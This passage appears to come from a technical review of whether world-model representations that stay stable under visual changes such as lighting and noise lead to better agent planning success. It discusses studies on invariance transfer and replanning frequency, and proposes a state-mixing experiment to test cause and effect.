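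Each network learned to recognize 30 objects under three kinds of alteration. The researchers then froze it and trained a new linear output layer to recognize 30 other objects. They compared pairs of networks that had learned the same objects. In each pair, one network had trained on the kinds of alteration used in the new task, and the other had trained on three different kinds. Both had trained on altered pictures, so that alone could not explain a difference between them.

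Having the right invariances mattered as much as, and often more than, the number of training images, the network design or the choice of training objects. In most cases, networks kept much of their learned invariance when shown new kinds of objects. Speicher and colleagues found similar trends with real-world image collections.

Invariance to the wrong features could lower accuracy on the new task. For example, an agent that has to move the red block would fail if it ignored colour. A single score for stability under all changes would therefore be a poor guide to performance.

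Speicher and colleagues also cite earlier work in which networks trained to resist small adversarial changes to their input were less accurate than ordinary networks on their original task but did better on new ones. Choosing by accuracy on the original task would therefore have favored the networks that did worse on new tasks.

These results apply to world models only indirectly. The networks classified still pictures and did not predict what would happen next or choose actions. The new output layer also trained on altered pictures from the new task, whereas a robot that encounters new lighting for the first time has had no chance to adjust to it.

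### Other explanations for the link

Training on altered pictures can make a state more stable and also improve the agent in other ways. An and colleagues found that some LeWM models trained with noise also improved on clean pictures. Noise training also exposes the predictor to disturbed states, so the predictor may learn to handle them even if the encoder's output moves as much as before. A tester might then credit the encoder for a benefit that came from the predictor.

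Training on altered pictures doesn't always help. Srivastava and colleagues trained PPO with random changes of brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. When surfaces, lighting, sky and objects all changed, this version reached 35 percent of its goals, compared with 29 percent for ordinary PPO. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between their losses ran from −2 to 14 points, so the benefit was uncertain.

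The small number of models is another weakness. With three teachers, the most stable version would also be the most successful one time in three by chance. Testing seven kinds of visual change doesn't fix this, because every test uses the same three versions. The nine-backbone comparison covers more models, but they differ in size, design and training data as well as in how they respond to nuisances.

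How much harm a shift in the state does also depends on how often the agent looks at the scene. Toso and colleagues' planner takes one action and then plans again from a new picture. Maes and colleagues use 25-step plans on Push-T, so the agent plans only twice in a 50-step attempt, and one misleading picture can spoil half of the attempt. The same shift could therefore do much more harm on Push-T than in PointMaze.

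Replanning can correct a mistake only if the agent has enough time. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot approaching a partly hidden obstacle. If the internal state loses the obstacle's location, the model may predict a clear path and the planner may choose it. A delay in carrying out the next command may then leave too little time to stop. The same error would look harmless in a laboratory task that lets the robot try again.

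Success is also a coarse measure, because it records only whether the final position is within a limit. In the drawer experiment, Lee and Zhang also measured the distance from the goal at the end of each attempt. Among tasks solved with clean input, this distance grew about as often under visual faults (85 of 150 cases) as under timing faults (79 of 150). But it grew by at least 40 millimetres in 32 cases under visual faults and only 3 under timing faults, so the visual faults mainly produced occasional large errors. Lee and Zhang chose the 40-millimetre threshold after seeing the results, so a new experiment should check this pattern.

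### An experiment to isolate the effect of stability

To find out whether movement of the state causes failures, an experimenter should change only that movement. A simulator makes this possible. At every step of an attempt, it can render the same situation twice, once with the original lighting (x) and once with new lighting (x′). The experimenter then gives the planner a mixture of the two internal states:

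z_α = enc(x) + α · (enc(x′) − enc(x))

With α = 0, the planner receives the clean state, and with α = 1, the state the new lighting produces. With α = 0.5, the lighting moves the state half as far. The encoder, predictor, planner, goal picture and random draws stay the same, so any consistent difference in success comes from the displacement. If success falls as α rises, the displacement is causing the drop.

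The experimenter should repeat the test with displacements of the same length, some in random directions and others in directions that separate different true states, to see whether length or direction matters more. Other runs should vary how often the agent replans. Each condition needs several hundred tasks, repeated clean runs and a record of the final distance from the goal.

Lee and Zhang ran a small test of this kind. They took delayed frame histories and restored only the latest frame, while keeping the physical situation the same. In 7 of 10 cases, the planner's choice moved closer to the one it made from a fully clean history. They did not test whether the robot then succeeded more often.

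The mixing experiment has two limits. A mixed state may be unlike anything the encoder normally produces, and the predictor may respond to it unusually. Setting α to 0 also restores any information that the new lighting has hidden, so the experimenter must use changes that leave the true state readable.

Mixing states also can't show whether training for stability produces a better model. Testing this requires pairs of models that start from the same random weights and train on the same clean and altered pictures. One model in each pair would also be penalized for the distance between its two states for a test pair. The experimenter would vary the penalty's strength, repeat the training several times, and check that both models do equally well on clean pictures, retain the same facts about the true state, and keep different true states equally far apart.

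If the penalized model then did better under new lighting, the experimenter could move its state further in the direction the lighting already moves it, until the total displacement matched the other model's. Both displacements would be measured relative to the distance between different true states. If the advantage disappeared, greater stability probably caused it. If the advantage remained, the penalty must have helped in some other way.
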